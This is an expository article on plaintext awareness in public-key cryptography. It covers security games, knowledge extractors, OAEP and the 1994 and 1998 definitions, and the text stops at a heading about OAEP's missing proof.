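# Plaintext awareness as a cryptographic definition of an adversary knowing what it produces

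## What it means for a program to know something, and why encryption needed a definition

A public-key encryption scheme is plaintext aware if no efficient program can produce a valid ciphertext (an encrypted message that the recipient's software will accept) without knowing the plaintext, the message inside it. Mihir Bellare and Phillip Rogaway introduced plaintext awareness in 1994 as a tool for proving that encryption withstands attackers who can get the recipient to decrypt ciphertexts for them.

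Dent (2006), in *The Cramer-Shoup Encryption Scheme Is Plaintext Aware in the Standard Model*, called plaintext awareness "a simple concept with a difficult explanation", and its history supports him. The 1994 definition turned out to be too weak for its purpose. Bellare, Desai and colleagues (1998), in *Relations Among Notions of Security for Public-Key Encryption Schemes*, strengthened it, but their version still relied on an idealised kind of hash function. A definition published in 2003 removed the idealised function but required senders to register a key with an authority. A definition for ordinary public-key encryption that needed neither came in 2004. Most of the difficulty comes from the word "knowing". It is much harder to say what it means for a program to know a message it never outputs than what it means to output one, and cryptographers had to settle that before they could prove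 anything about plaintext awareness.

### Encryption schemes, attackers and proofs

A public-key encryption scheme consists of three programs. The key generation program takes a number k, the security parameter, which sets how long the keys are, and outputs a public key and a matching private key. The encryption program uses the public key, which anyone may have, to turn a message into a ciphertext. The decryption program uses the private key, which only the recipient has, to turn the ciphertext back into the message. If its input is not a proper ciphertext, it returns a special symbol meaning "invalid".

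Encryption has to involve chance. Otherwise, an attacker who suspected that a message was either "yes" or "no" could encrypt both words under the public key and see which result matched the ciphertext. So the encryption program draws random bits, which give the same message many possible ciphertexts. The random bits that a program uses are called its random coins. A program's code, inputs and random coins together determine everything it does, so running it again with the same inputs and coins repeats every step.

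Security definitions consider only efficient attackers, which in this field means programs whose running time stays below some fixed power of k, such as k^3. That rules out trying all 2^k possible keys. An efficient attacker may still guess a key by luck, so the definitions allow a negligible chance of success, one that eventually falls below 1/k^c for every constant c. For example, 2^-k is negligible but 1/k^10 is not, because an attacker with that chance would probably succeed by repeating its attempt k^10 times, which still counts as efficient. At k = 100, 1/k^10 is only one in 10^20, so this asymptotic definition can sometimes differ from what a working engineer would call safe.

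Nobody knows how to prove outright that a practical scheme defeats every efficient attacker, so cryptographers prove security conditionally, by reduction. They assume that an efficient attacker exists and use it to build a second program, the reduction, which solves a problem they believe no efficient program can solve. If they are right about the problem, the attacker cannot exist. The difficulty is that the reduction must convincingly imitate a real attack. It must supply the public key, the ciphertexts and the answers to the attacker's queries, and an attacker that could detect the imitation might stop working.

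Many such proofs rely on a random oracle. A hash function is a public program that converts a string of any length into a short, scrambled-looking one. The random oracle replaces it with a truly random function that all parties, including the attacker, can use only by submitting queries. A new query gets a fresh random answer, and a repeated query gets the same answer as before. The reduction simulates the oracle, so it sees every query the attacker makes. *Plaintext Awareness via Key Registration* (Herzog, Liskov and Micali, 2003) describes this as a "window" into the program that does the encrypting, because even an adversary that tries not to know what it is doing has to write out each bit of its query. Deployed software has no such oracle. It uses an ordinary hash function whose code an attacker can run in private, and the proof does not strictly cover that case. Cryptographers call the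 setting in which hash functions are ordinary programs the standard model.

### Three games

Cryptographers use a game between an attacker and a challenger to define what it means for encryption to keep a secret. The basic game has four steps.

1. The challenger generates a pair of keys and gives the attacker the public one.
2. The attacker chooses two messages of equal length, m0 and m1.
3. The challenger picks one of the two at random, encrypts it and gives the attacker the result, the challenge ciphertext.
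4. The attacker guesses which message the challenge ciphertext contains.

An attacker who guesses blindly wins half the time, so a scheme is secure if no efficient attacker wins with probability more than negligibly above one half. The two messages must have equal length because ordinary encryption does not hide their length. The standard is strict because the attacker picks both messages and needs to learn only one bit.

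The game as it stands defines indistinguishability under chosen-plaintext attack (IND-CPA), which Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali proposed under another name. "Chosen plaintext" means that the attacker can encrypt whatever it likes, which is always possible in the public-key setting. Moni Naor and Moti Yung strengthened the attacker by adding a decryption oracle, which decrypts any ciphertext the attacker submits. In their game, IND-CCA1, the attacker loses the oracle before the challenge ciphertext appears. Cryptographers also call this a lunchtime attack, because it resembles using a machine left unattended over lunch. In the IND-CCA2 game, due to Charles Rackoff and Daniel Simon, the attacker keeps the oracle to the end and can have it decrypt anything except the challenge ciphertext. The digit is the number of stages of the game in which the attacker has the oracle.

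The difference between the last two games matters because of malleability. A scheme is malleable if an attacker can turn one ciphertext into another whose message bears a known relation to the first, such as turning an encryption of x into an encryption of x + 1, without having to learn x. Bellare and colleagues give an example that turns any IND-CCA1 secure scheme into a new one that encrypts each message twice, once as it stands and once with every bit flipped. Decryption uses only the first half of the ciphertext. The new scheme is still IND-CCA1 secure, but anyone who swaps the two halves of a ciphertext gets a valid encryption of the flipped message. An attacker can therefore win the IND-CCA2 game by swapping the halves of the challenge ciphertext and submitting the result to the decryption oracle, which the rules allow because it is a different string. The oracle returns the flipped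 message, and the attacker flips it back.

Bellare and colleagues concede that an attacker who can decrypt every ciphertext except its target looks artificial if read literally, but they point out that much the same situation arises when two parties use encryption to agree on a session key. They also cite Daniel Bleichenbacher, who had recently shown that PKCS #1, a popular form of RSA encryption, falls short even of IND-CCA1, and had described a widely used protocol in which this weakness did damage. They recommended aiming for IND-CCA2 because they proved that it rules out malleability and implies every other notion in their comparison.

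### The hope behind plaintext awareness

Proving IND-CCA2 security is hard because the reduction must answer the attacker's decryption queries without full knowledge of the private key. Birkett and Dent (2014), in *Security Models and Proof Strategies for Plaintext-Aware Encryption*, observe that even pointless queries cause difficulty. An attacker might encrypt the word "hello" and submit the ciphertext for decryption. It learns nothing if "hello" comes back, but any other answer would show that the reduction was not really decrypting the ciphertext.

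If the attacker already knows the message in every ciphertext it can make, the decryption oracle gives it no new information, so a scheme that is IND-CPA secure should also be IND-CCA2 secure. The argument is a reduction. It starts with an attacker that wins the IND-CCA2 game noticeably more than half the time, and treats it as a ciphertext creator, the program whose knowledge is in question. If the scheme is plaintext aware, there is a plaintext extractor, a second efficient program that can work out the message in each ciphertext the creator makes. The extractor can then answer the creator's decryption queries. The creator cannot distinguish these answers from real ones, so it wins about as often as before. Together, the two programs need no decryption oracle, so they form an attacker that wins the IND-CPA game, which means the scheme was not IND-CPA secure.

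This would save considerable work, because IND-CPA security is comparatively easy to establish and plaintext awareness would raise it to the stronger notion in a single step. Birkett (2010), in *On Plaintext-Aware Public-Key Encryption Schemes*, calls the finished form of the result the "fundamental theorem of plaintext awareness", since it was the original reason for studying the property.

The sketch does not account for the challenge ciphertext. In the IND-CCA2 game, the attacker receives this ciphertext, which it did not make and whose message it does not know, and may try to build new ciphertexts from it. In the scheme with the two swappable halves, the attacker can produce a new, valid ciphertext this way without knowing its message. A definition that considers only ciphertexts made from scratch therefore leaves the argument for IND-CCA2 security incomplete. It does support IND-CCA1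 security, because in that game the decryption oracle closes before the challenge ciphertext arrives.

Plaintext awareness is a demanding condition that suffices for IND-CCA2 security, but there are other ways to prove that security. A proof can answer decryption queries using private information that the attacker lacks, and show that the answers do not leak too much of it. Birkett and Dent note that a proof can also let the attacker learn some messages it did not know, and show that these have no bearing on the challenge ciphertext. Plaintext awareness was attractive because it promised to explain why a decryption oracle is useless to an attacker, while other proofs establish only that the oracle is useless.

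### Knowledge as what a program could output

The hope depends on defining precisely what it means for the attacker to know the message. Cryptographers had already faced that problem in the 1980s while working on interactive proofs, in which one program (the prover) convinces another (the verifier) that a claim is true by answering its questions.

Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff (1985), in *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof-Systems*, tied knowledge to computing power. On their account, a communication conveys knowledge only if it carries the output of a computation that the receiver could not have performed alone. A thousand random bits therefore carry a thousand bits of information but no knowledge, since the receiver could have generated random bits itself. The usual way to prove that a network has a Hamiltonian tour, a closed route that visits every point exactly once, is to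 exhibit one, which reveals more than the fact that a tour exists. The journal version, *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems* (Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff, 1989), defines a zero-knowledge proof as one that conveys no knowledge beyond the correctness of the statement.

That work concerned what a receiver gains. Feige, Fiat and Shamir (1987), in *Zero Knowledge Proofs of Identity*, turned to what the prover already knows. Every whole number greater than one has a prime factorisation, so proving that a given number has one is useless, but proving that the prover knows the factorisation may be very useful. They used proofs of this general kind to let people identify themselves without revealing a password. To explain what such a proof establishes, they took up an informal remark by Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff that a program A knows a value S if some efficient machine with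 complete control over A can print S.

This notion of knowledge is broad, and Feige and colleagues warned that A may not be "aware" of what it knows in this sense. The value might be in a part of A's code that never runs, or appear only briefly in A's working memory. It might also be recoverable only by running A many times with different random coins and combining the results.

Bellare and Goldreich (1992), in *On Defining Proofs of Knowledge*, express the same idea by saying that the prover knows a value if it "can be modified" so that it outputs the value. They call the efficient program that recovers the value a knowledge extractor. Manuel Blum's protocol for Hamiltonian tours, which Feige and colleagues analyse, shows how an extractor works. In each round the prover converts the problem into two complementary subproblems, and the verifier picks one and asks for its solution. Either solution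 alone is safe to reveal, but in general the two together yield the tour. A prover that could solve only one subproblem per round would have to guess which one the verifier would pick, and over many rounds it would almost certainly fail. So a prover that succeeds reliably must, in some round, be able to solve both. The extractor runs the prover to that point, collects one solution, resets the prover to its earlier state, asks for the other solution and assembles the tour.

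Bellare and Goldreich objected that earlier definitions did not cover provers that succeed only rarely. They required the extractor always to succeed, but allowed its average running time to grow as the prover's chance of convincing the verifier shrinks. One of their examples, which is close to plaintext awareness, was an existing proposal that a decryption service should decrypt a ciphertext only for someone who first proves, by interacting with it, that they already know the message. Bellare and Goldreich considered the proposal sound, but thought its security argument lacked rigor because the available definitions of knowledge could not support it. Under plaintext awareness, anyone who submits a valid ciphertext should likewise already know the message, but they don't have to prove it interactively.

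Birkett and Dent illustrate the underlying notion with modular powers. Fix a large prime p and a base g, and write g^x for the remainder left after dividing the product of x copies of g by p. Going from x to g^x is quick. Going back from g^x to x is the discrete logarithm problem, which cryptographers assume to be infeasible when p is large and well chosen. Consider a program that receives g and g^x for a random x. It does not know x, since no efficient alteration of the program could print x. It does know g^(x+1), because one extra line of code, multiplying g^x by g, would print that. With toy numbers, take p = 23, g = 5 and x = 6. The program receives 5 and 8, and a single multiplication gives 40, which leaves remainder 17, the value of 5^7. (With a prime this small it could also find x by trying every exponent, so the contrast only appears at realistic sizes.)

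Two features of the example carry over to encryption. First, a program can have all the information about x and still not know x, solely because its running time is limited. The value g^x determines x completely, provided x is smaller than the number of distinct powers of g, so an onlooker with unlimited time could find x from g^x. Second, the definition must require the altered program to be about as fast as the original. Otherwise every program would count as knowing x, because it could be altered to search for x.

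The other feature is that the program counts as knowing g^(x+1) even if it never computes it, for example because it ignores its inputs and halts. This is doubtful as an account of what people mean by knowing, because people often fail to draw easy conclusions, and we hesitate to say that they knew them anyway. But it is the right notion for the security argument, where the question is whether a decryption oracle gives the attacker anything it could not have computed itself with little extra work. If a slightly modified attacker could have printed the answer, the oracle has added nothing, regardless of what the original attacker computed.

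### Why the extractor must see more than the ciphertext

Applied to encryption, the idea requires that for every efficient ciphertext creator there is an efficient plaintext extractor, a program that recovers the messages in the creator's ciphertexts. The definition must also specify the extractor's inputs. Dent explains that giving it only the ciphertext and the public key would make the definition useless, because any scheme that met it in the standard model would fail to be IND-CPA secure.

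The reason is that "every creator" includes the honest program that picks a random message and encrypts it exactly as the scheme prescribes. By the definition, some extractor can recover this program's messages from its ciphertexts and the public key alone. An attacker in the IND-CPA game can then choose m0 and m1 at random and run that extractor on the challenge ciphertext. Because the challenge is an honest encryption of a random message, the extractor returns whichever of m0 and m1 was encrypted, and the attacker wins almost every time. Anyone who intercepted an honestly encrypted random message could read it the same way, so a scheme could meet the definition only if it hid nothing.

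The definition lets the extractor depend on the creator, but that alone is not enough. It helps if the creator always encrypts the same message, written into its code, because the extractor's code can then contain that message too. The honest encryptor, however, draws its message from its random coins, which differ from run to run. An extractor that has the creator's code but not its coins can recover the message no better than a bystander can.

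Giving the extractor the private key does not help either. The scheme's own decryption program would then serve as an extractor for every creator, so every scheme would count as plaintext aware, even those in which it is easy to make a ciphertext without knowing the message. In unpadded RSA, for example, every whole number below a certain bound is the encryption of some message, so a creator can submit a random number without knowing what it decrypts to. A good definition has to exclude unpadded RSA but include a scheme in which the only feasible way to get a valid ciphertext is to start from a message.

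In Blum's protocol, the extractor resets the prover and sends it a different challenge. This technique does not transfer directly to encryption either, because the creator of a ciphertext produces it without receiving a challenge. Running the creator again with the same coins gives the same ciphertext, and running it with new coins gives a different one, which need not reveal anything about the message in the first.

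So the extractor needs something that the creator has and a bystander lacks. Birkett pictures it watching over the creator's shoulder. If the creator encrypts a message, the extractor sees this and reports the message. If the creator does anything else, the extractor can declare the ciphertext invalid with some confidence, because in a plaintext-aware scheme no other method should yield a valid one. Cryptographers have tried giving the extractor the creator's queries to a random oracle, as Bellare and Rogaway did in 1994 for their encryption scheme OAEP. Other approaches rely on a key that the sender has registered in advance by proving knowledge of its secret half, or give the extractor the creator's random coins.

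## The 1994 definition: reading the adversary's hash queries

Plaintext awareness came out of a practical problem with RSA. In the early 1990s, the encryption methods in use were fast but had no proof of security, while the schemes with proofs were too slow to use. In *Optimal Asymmetric Encryption*, Bellare and Rogaway looked for a provably secure scheme that was as efficient as the methods already in use. It had to encrypt with only one application of the RSA function and decrypt with only one application of its inverse, and the ciphertext could be no longer than a single RSA output. They called their solution OAEP and defined plaintext awareness to describe what was good about it.

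### How OAEP encrypts

OAEP works with any trapdoor permutation. This is a public function f that sends each k-bit string to a different k-bit string. Anyone can compute f, but only someone who holds a secret, the trapdoor, can feasibly invert it. RSA is the usual candidate. (Its inputs are numbers below a certain bound rather than all k-bit strings, which calls for a small adjustment.)

Encrypting a message x as f(x) would be unsafe, because the same message would always produce the same ciphertext and because f(x) can reveal a good deal about x even when f is hard to invert. Engineers therefore combined the message with random bits and applied f to the combination. PKCS #1, the format that Bleichenbacher later attacked, left the message nearly unchanged and put random bytes beside it. Bellare and Rogaway saw no compelling reason to believe that a message embedded in this way is as hard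 to recover as the whole input of f. They pointed out that if trapdoor permutations exist, this kind of encryption is completely insecure for at least one of them.

OAEP scrambles the message first, with two hash functions, G and H, which the proofs treat as random oracles. In the formulas below, ‖ joins two strings end to end. The symbol ⊕ (exclusive or) compares two strings of equal length bit by bit and gives 0 where they agree and 1 where they differ, so applying ⊕ twice with the same string restores the original. The parameter k0 is the number of random bits and k1 the number of redundant ones, which leaves n = k − k0 − k1 bits for the message. To encrypt x, the sender picks a random string r of k0 bits and computes:

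- s = (x ‖ 0^k1) ⊕ G(r)
- t = r ⊕ H(s)
- y = f(s ‖ t)

Here 0^k1 is a run of k1 zeros, and y is the ciphertext. G(r) is long enough to mask the padded message, and H(s) is just long enough to mask r.

To decrypt, the recipient uses the trapdoor to recover s ‖ t from y, then computes r = t ⊕ H(s) and s ⊕ G(r). The last result should be the message followed by k1 zeros. If the zeros are there, the decryption program returns the message; otherwise it rejects the ciphertext as invalid.

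Because of the two masks, an attacker needs the entire input of f to learn anything about the message. Without all of s, the attacker cannot compute H(s), and so cannot recover r or G(r), which masks the message. An attacker who has all of s but only part of t is missing part of r, and so still cannot compute G(r). Bellare and Rogaway used this reasoning to prove that any attacker who wins the IND-CPA game can be used to build a program that inverts f.

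The zeros aren't needed for secrecy, since Bellare and Rogaway's basic version omits them and has essentially the same IND-CPA proof. But in the basic version, every k-bit string is the encryption of some message, because f is a permutation and the recipient checks nothing. A creator can therefore output random bits without knowing what they decrypt to, just as with unpadded RSA. When the recipient checks for k1 zeros, only one string in 2^k1 is valid, so a creator that wants a valid one has to control the padding.

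Bellare and Rogaway proposed a version of OAEP for RSA and the Secure Hash Algorithm that adds to the message 128 random bits, 128 zeros, and 64 bits for the message length and other data. A 512-bit key, the smallest they allowed, then leaves room for a 192-bit message, enough for three 64-bit keys. A different scheme they had published the year before had proofs of both non-malleability and chosen-ciphertext security, but its ciphertexts were n + k + k1 bits long. With a 192-bit message and 128 bits of redundancy, that is 832 bits, compared with 512 for OAEP.

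### What the definition requires

The 1994 definition describes an experiment with a ciphertext creator and a plaintext extractor.

1. The experiment generates a key pair and picks the functions G and H at random.
2. The creator receives the public encryption program, queries G and H as it likes, and outputs a string y.
3. A transcript records each string that the creator submitted to G or H, together with the answer.
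4. The extractor receives the public encryption program, y and the transcript. It outputs either a message or the symbol for "invalid".

The extractor fails if its output differs from what the recipient's decryption program would return for y. It therefore has to be right about invalid strings as well as valid ones; otherwise an attacker could tell it from a real decryption oracle. It is a (t, ε)-plaintext extractor for that creator if it takes at most t steps and fails with probability at most ε. The definition uses explicit numbers instead of "efficient" and "negligible" because Bellare and Rogaway wanted results that a user could apply to a key of a particular size.

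Bellare and Rogaway describe the extractor as universal, meaning that one algorithm should work for every creator. The general idea of knowledge as what a program could output is less demanding, since each creator can have its own extractor. The extractor is not given the creator's code, memory or random coins, and it cannot run the creator again. It also cannot query G and H itself, though Bellare and Rogaway thought this made no difference, because the answers to any queries the creator did not make are random anyway.

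They considered giving the extractor the adversary's coins too, and decided against it only because OAEP satisfies the stricter definition that withholds them. They wrote that without random oracles they "would definitely allow" the extractor to have the coins, as the 2004 definition does.

An extractor must recover the message from an honest encryption without the private key, even though a bystander who sees only the ciphertext y must not be able to. The extractor can do this because it also has the transcript of the encryptor's hash queries. Anyone who encrypts with OAEP must query G(r) and H(s), so the transcript contains r and s, from which the extractor can compute the message.

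### Why the extractor succeeds

The extractor pairs each r that the creator submitted to G with each s that the creator submitted to H. For each pair, it computes t = r ⊕ H(s), using the recorded answer for H(s), and applies f to s ‖ t. If the result is y, the extractor has found the input of f without inverting f. It then checks whether s ⊕ G(r) ends in k1 zeros, and if so it returns the first n bits as the message. If no pair passes both tests, it declares y invalid.

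Every string y determines one particular s, t and r through the decryption equations, whether or not its creator ever used them. If the creator submitted that r to G and that s to H, the transcript contains the right combination, so the extractor gives the same answer as the decryption program would.

Suppose instead that the creator never queried G at r. It might have picked s, queried H at s, picked t and output f(s ‖ t). It could easily compute r, but it chose y independently of the random string G(r), so the last k1 bits of s ⊕ G(r) are all zero with probability 2^-k1. The extractor rejects y as invalid, which is wrong only if those bits are all zero.

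A creator might also ask for G(r) without asking for H(s). In that case H(s) is random from its point of view, so r = t ⊕ H(s) is random too, and each query to G has a 2^-k0 chance of being r. For example, a creator could choose a string r', ask for G(r'), build a properly padded s from the answer and guess t. The recipient would compute t ⊕ H(s), almost certainly get a different string from r', and unmask s with the wrong string.

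Adding the two error probabilities gives the theorem. If the creator makes q_gen queries to G and q_hash queries to H, the extractor fails with probability at most q_gen·2^-k0 + 2^-k1. The time bound is the creator's running time plus roughly q_gen·q_hash evaluations of f, one for each pair of a G query and an H query.

This argument does not require f to be hard to invert. If f returned its input unchanged, anyone could read every ciphertext, and the scheme would still satisfy the 1994 definition with the same bound. Plaintext awareness in this sense concerns only how people can make ciphertexts, so a security proof must establish IND-CPA security separately.

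With k0 = k1 = 128 and 2^60 queries to each function, the probability of failure is at most 2^-68 + 2^-128, or about one in 3 × 10^20. The running time is a bigger problem. Trying all 2^120 combinations would take some 40 billion years on a computer that evaluated f 10^18 times a second. This is acceptable asymptotically, since the product of two polynomials is a polynomial, but factoring a 1024-bit RSA modulus takes far less than 2^120 steps. An extractor with that much time could compute the private key and decrypt y without looking at the transcript, so its success would not be evidence of what the creator knew.

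Bellare and Rogaway left open whether some other scheme could reduce the work of extraction from the product of q_gen and q_hash to their sum. For OAEP itself, the extractor can avoid most of the work by testing the padding first. The string s ⊕ G(r) ends in k1 zeros exactly when s and G(r) have the same last k1 bits, so the extractor can sort the recorded answers from G by their last 128 bits and look up each s there. The chance that any two of 2^60 random answers share those bits is about 2^-9, so each s normally matches at most one answer, and the extractor evaluates f at most about 2^60 times.

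The IND-CPA proof has the same factor of q_gen·q_hash, but this shortcut does not help there because the reduction must recognise r before it chooses the answer G(r). In *OAEP Reconsidered*, Shoup judged the general reductions for OAEP and for his own variant too inefficient to give a meaningful guarantee for 1024-bit RSA.

### A twelve-bit example

Take n = k0 = k1 = 4, so that f acts on strings of 12 bits. A creator wants to encrypt x = 1011 and draws r = 0110. It submits r to G and receives 11010010. The padded message is 10110000, so

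s = 10110000 ⊕ 11010010 = 01100010.

It submits s to H and receives 0011, which gives t = 0110 ⊕ 0011 = 0101. The ciphertext is y = f(011000100101).

Suppose the creator also made two queries it didn't need, and received G(1001) = 00111100 and H(11110000) = 1010. The extractor now has two values of r and two of s, and tries all four combinations.

| r | s | t = r ⊕ H(s) | s ⊕ G(r) | Does f(s ‖ t) equal y? |
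|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0110 | 01100010 | 0101 | 10110000 | yes |
| 0110 | 11110000 | 1100 | 00100010 | no |
| 1001 | 01100010 | 1010 | 01011110 | no |
| 1001 | 11110000 | 0011 | 11001100 | no |

Since f never sends two inputs to the same output, only one row can match y. In that row s ⊕ G(r) ends in four zeros, and its first four bits, 1011, are the message.

At this size the theorem gives only a weak guarantee. With two queries to G, the bound on the probability of failure is 2/16 + 1/16, or 3/16. Even a creator that makes no queries and outputs 12 random bits produces a valid ciphertext one time in sixteen, and the extractor wrongly classifies it as invalid because the transcript is empty.

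In the same example, a creator can make a valid ciphertext without starting from a message. It can ask for G(0110), receive 11010010, and choose as s any string with the same last four bits, such as 10010010. It then asks for H(s) and finishes the ciphertext as usual. The ciphertext encrypts 0100, the first four bits of s ⊕ G(r), although the creator never chose or wrote down that message. The extractor finds the message from the transcript, and the creator could have found it with a single ⊕.

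In Birkett's informal account of plaintext awareness, anyone who makes a valid ciphertext must have started from a message and encrypted it. The 1994 definition is looser because it allows any method of making the ciphertext, as long as the message can be worked out from the adversary's hash queries. This fits the notion that a program knows what it could output.

### What the oracle contributes

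An extractor for Blum's protocol has to interrupt the prover, reset it and run it again. The OAEP extractor only reads a list, so it can work while the creator is still running. This suits a reduction that has to answer decryption queries as they arrive. *Online-Extractability in the Quantum Random-Oracle Model* (2021) describes an extractor with a similar advantage for commitments, the digital counterpart of sealed envelopes. That extractor leaves the course of the experiment unchanged, so it can work while the attacker is still running.

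This convenience depends entirely on the transcript, which exists only because the creator has to consult the random oracle as a separate party. Herzog and colleagues, who compared the oracle to a window into the creator, stress that the definition needs it "not only to be random, but also to be an oracle". They concede that ordinary programs can sometimes replace a random oracle, but see no hope of that here. A better hash function would not help, because the difficulty is unrelated to how random its outputs look.

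With an ordinary hash function, the creator computes G and H itself and leaves no list of inputs. It could even avoid holding r in one place, for instance by storing two random-looking strings whose XOR is r and computing the hash from the two pieces. Even an extractor that could inspect the creator's whole memory would have to recognise r there, and someone may have written the creator's program specifically to prevent that.

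The objection is that the definition relies on the oracle to reveal what the creator knows. It avoids the hard question of how to find knowledge inside a program, because the creator has to send everything relevant to the oracle before it can proceed. Bellare and Rogaway did not claim that a proof with ideal hash functions is a proof about real ones, but they argued that it gives much more assurance than ad hoc design. That is a reasonable defence of assuming that a good hash function behaves like a random one. But relying on the transcript also requires assuming that the attacker will evaluate the hash function only in a way that an observer can follow.

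In *Non Observability in the Random Oracle Model*, Ananth and Bhaskar (2012) separated two powers of a reduction that simulates a random oracle. The reduction can choose the oracle's answers, and it can watch the queries. Cryptographers had argued at length about the first power, but as far as Ananth and Bhaskar knew, nobody had identified the second as an artificial feature of the model. They removed the second power and checked which results still held. Two signature schemes remained secure, as they expected, because the proofs rely on choosing the answers. They showed that a proof of knowledge designed by Marc Fischlin can have no extractor of the required kind unless the extractor watches the queries. They also constructed a commitment scheme with an extractor that works without watching the queries.

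Alamati, Maram and Masny, in *Non-Observable Quantum Random Oracle Model*, likewise regard watching the queries as a strong assumption that seems to significantly limit the class of attackers a proof covers. They found that a much simpler commitment, the hash of the message together with a random string, also has an extractor that doesn't need the queries. So extraction is possible without the transcript, at least for commitments and as long as the hash function is still ideal. These results do not help the 1994 definition, whose extractor works only from the transcript. Alamati and colleagues also caution that some schemes are secure with a random oracle but insecure with every actual hash function, an older problem that their weaker model does not solve.

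A quantum program can evaluate a hash function on a superposition, a combination of many inputs at once, which leaves no definite list of queries to record. *Online-Extractability in the Quantum Random-Oracle Model* proves that an extractor can still recover the string inside a hash-based commitment. The program has to output the commitment as an ordinary string of bits, which requires a measurement that collapses the superposition.

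It was hard to see an alternative to the 1994 definition. Despite their criticism, Herzog and colleagues thought that plaintext awareness looked essentially impossible without some outside help. Bellare and Rogaway were more optimistic, writing that a definition without random oracles "is easily obtained" by adding the coins, but they asked whether any scheme could satisfy one under a standard assumption. Birkett and Dent see no obvious counterpart of the 1994 definition in the standard model, and note that cryptographers waited a decade for a definition that schemes could meet there.

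### The claim about chosen-ciphertext attacks

Bellare and Rogaway valued plaintext awareness largely for what they believed it implied. They stated that in the random oracle model a plaintext-aware scheme is non-malleable and secure against chosen-ciphertext attack. They omitted the proofs, remarking that "the intuition is quite clear". They argued informally for chosen-ciphertext security, on the grounds that decryption tells the attacker nothing new, but gave no argument for non-malleability.

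Shoup observes that Bellare and Rogaway did not say which kind of chosen-ciphertext attack they meant. He accepts their proof that OAEP is plaintext aware in the 1994 sense, and agrees that this gives IND-CCA1 security. It does not give IND-CCA2 security, because the creator in the definition never receives a challenge ciphertext. OAEP still became the industry standard for RSA encryption, and Shoup suggests that this was partly because many people believed it had a security proof.

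## The gap in the 1994 definition and how it was repaired

In the 1994 definition, the creator starts with only the public key, but attackers on a real network also see ciphertexts that other people made. Those people made the hash queries behind the ciphertexts, so a transcript of the attacker's own queries does not contain them.

The problem appears if OAEP is changed so that encryption adds a 0 to the end of every ciphertext and decryption ignores the last bit. *Deniability, Plaintext-Awareness, and Non-Malleability in the Quantum and Post-Quantum Setting* (van Wier, 2023) uses this change to separate two quantum versions of plaintext awareness. The modified scheme still meets the 1994 definition, because an extractor can drop the last bit and run the OAEP extractor on the rest. It is also exactly as IND-CPA secure as OAEP. But an attacker can change the final 0 of a challenge ciphertext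 to a 1 and submit the result for decryption. This query is allowed because the string differs from the challenge, and the decryption oracle returns the secret message.

The attacker has turned one ciphertext into another that encrypts the same message, so the 1994 definition, even combined with IND-CPA security, implies neither IND-CCA2 security nor non-malleability. To justify the claims about OAEP, cryptographers needed a stronger definition and a proof that OAEP met it, but only the definition appeared in 1998.

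### The 1998 definition

Bellare and colleagues changed the 1994 definition by giving the creator an encryption oracle, a service that encrypts any message the creator submits. They called this change a "small but important refinement".

1. The experiment generates a key pair and picks the hash function at random.
2. The creator receives the public key and may query both the hash function and the encryption oracle.
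3. The experiment keeps two lists. One contains the creator's hash queries and their answers, and the other contains the ciphertexts that the encryption oracle returned.
4. The creator outputs a ciphertext y that is not on the list of ciphertexts.
5. The extractor receives the public key, both lists and y. It must return what the recipient's decryption program would return for y.

A single extractor has to work for every creator, with a negligible chance of failure. The scheme must also be IND-CPA secure, so a scheme that hides nothing no longer qualifies.

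The encryption oracle gives the creator ciphertexts without adding the hash queries behind them to the transcript. Anyone with the public key can already encrypt, but when the creator encrypts a message itself, its hash queries go into the transcript and the extractor can read the message from them. When the oracle encrypts, the extractor gets only the ciphertext. The oracle therefore stands in for eavesdropping, where the attacker has a ciphertext but not the hash queries used to make it.

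The experiment also withholds from the extractor the messages that the creator submitted to the encryption oracle, which makes the definition stricter than the informal idea of knowing one's plaintext. A creator could submit a message, alter the ciphertext it gets back, and know what the altered ciphertext contains. The scheme would still fail the definition if the extractor could not work out that plaintext from the lists. In effect, the extractor must treat every ciphertext from the oracle as if someone else had produced it. This strictness is useful because in the IND-CCA2 game the attacker chooses both candidate messages but does not know which one the challenge ciphertext contains.

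Bellare and colleagues observed that only schemes with a random oracle can meet this definition. Without hash queries to read, the extractor would have no information that an eavesdropper lacks. They also denied that a plaintext-aware scheme is equivalent to a secure scheme whose ciphertexts carry a non-interactive proof that the sender knows the message. Extractors for such proofs choose the public random string on which the proof depends, but the 1998 definition gives the extractor a public key that it cannot influence.

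### From plaintext awareness to IND-CCA2 security

The reduction from the first section works under the new definition, with the extractor answering the attacker's decryption queries. The extractor's list of overheard ciphertexts is empty until the attacker receives the challenge ciphertext, and contains the challenge from then on. The reduction has no access to the hash queries that the challenger made to produce the challenge, but an extractor that meets the 1998 definition does not need them.

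The definition guarantees the extractor's answers only for creators that have no decryption oracle, but an IND-CCA2 attacker has one and may base each query on earlier answers. Bellare and colleagues therefore defined a series of creators, one for each decryption query. The first creator runs the attacker until it makes a decryption query, and outputs that query as its ciphertext. The second uses the extractor to answer the first query, continues running the attacker, and outputs the next query. The rest follow the same pattern, so every decryption query is the output of a creator to which the guarantee applies.

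Creators late in the series must give the attacker a challenge ciphertext, which they get with a single call to the encryption oracle. They need the oracle because if a creator encrypted the challenge itself, its own hash queries would enter the transcript, and the extractor would see more than it does in the real reduction.

If the attacker makes q decryption queries and the extractor fails with probability at most δ on each, the reduction loses at most 2qδ of the attacker's advantage. With 2^30 queries and a failure probability of 2^-68, the loss is at most 2^-37. An extractor that was right only half the time would be useless, because the attacker would almost certainly notice a wrong answer. Non-malleability also follows.

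Bellare and colleagues also showed that IND-CCA2 security does not imply plaintext awareness. They took any IND-CCA2 secure scheme and changed only the key generation program, so that it also encrypts a random message and puts the ciphertext in the public key and the message in the private key. The new scheme is still IND-CCA2 secure, because an attacker could have made such a ciphertext on its own. But it is not plaintext aware, because a creator can copy the ciphertext from the public key and output it without making any hash queries or calling the encryption oracle. If an extractor could decrypt that ciphertext, an attacker in the IND-CPA game could break the original scheme by placing its challenge ciphertext in a copy of the public key and having the same extractor decrypt it.

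The example is contrived, but it shows that an attacker can produce a ciphertext without knowing its contents and do no harm, as long as the contents are unrelated to anyone's secrets. Plaintext awareness rules out producing such a ciphertext even when it is harmless.

### The missing proof for OAEP

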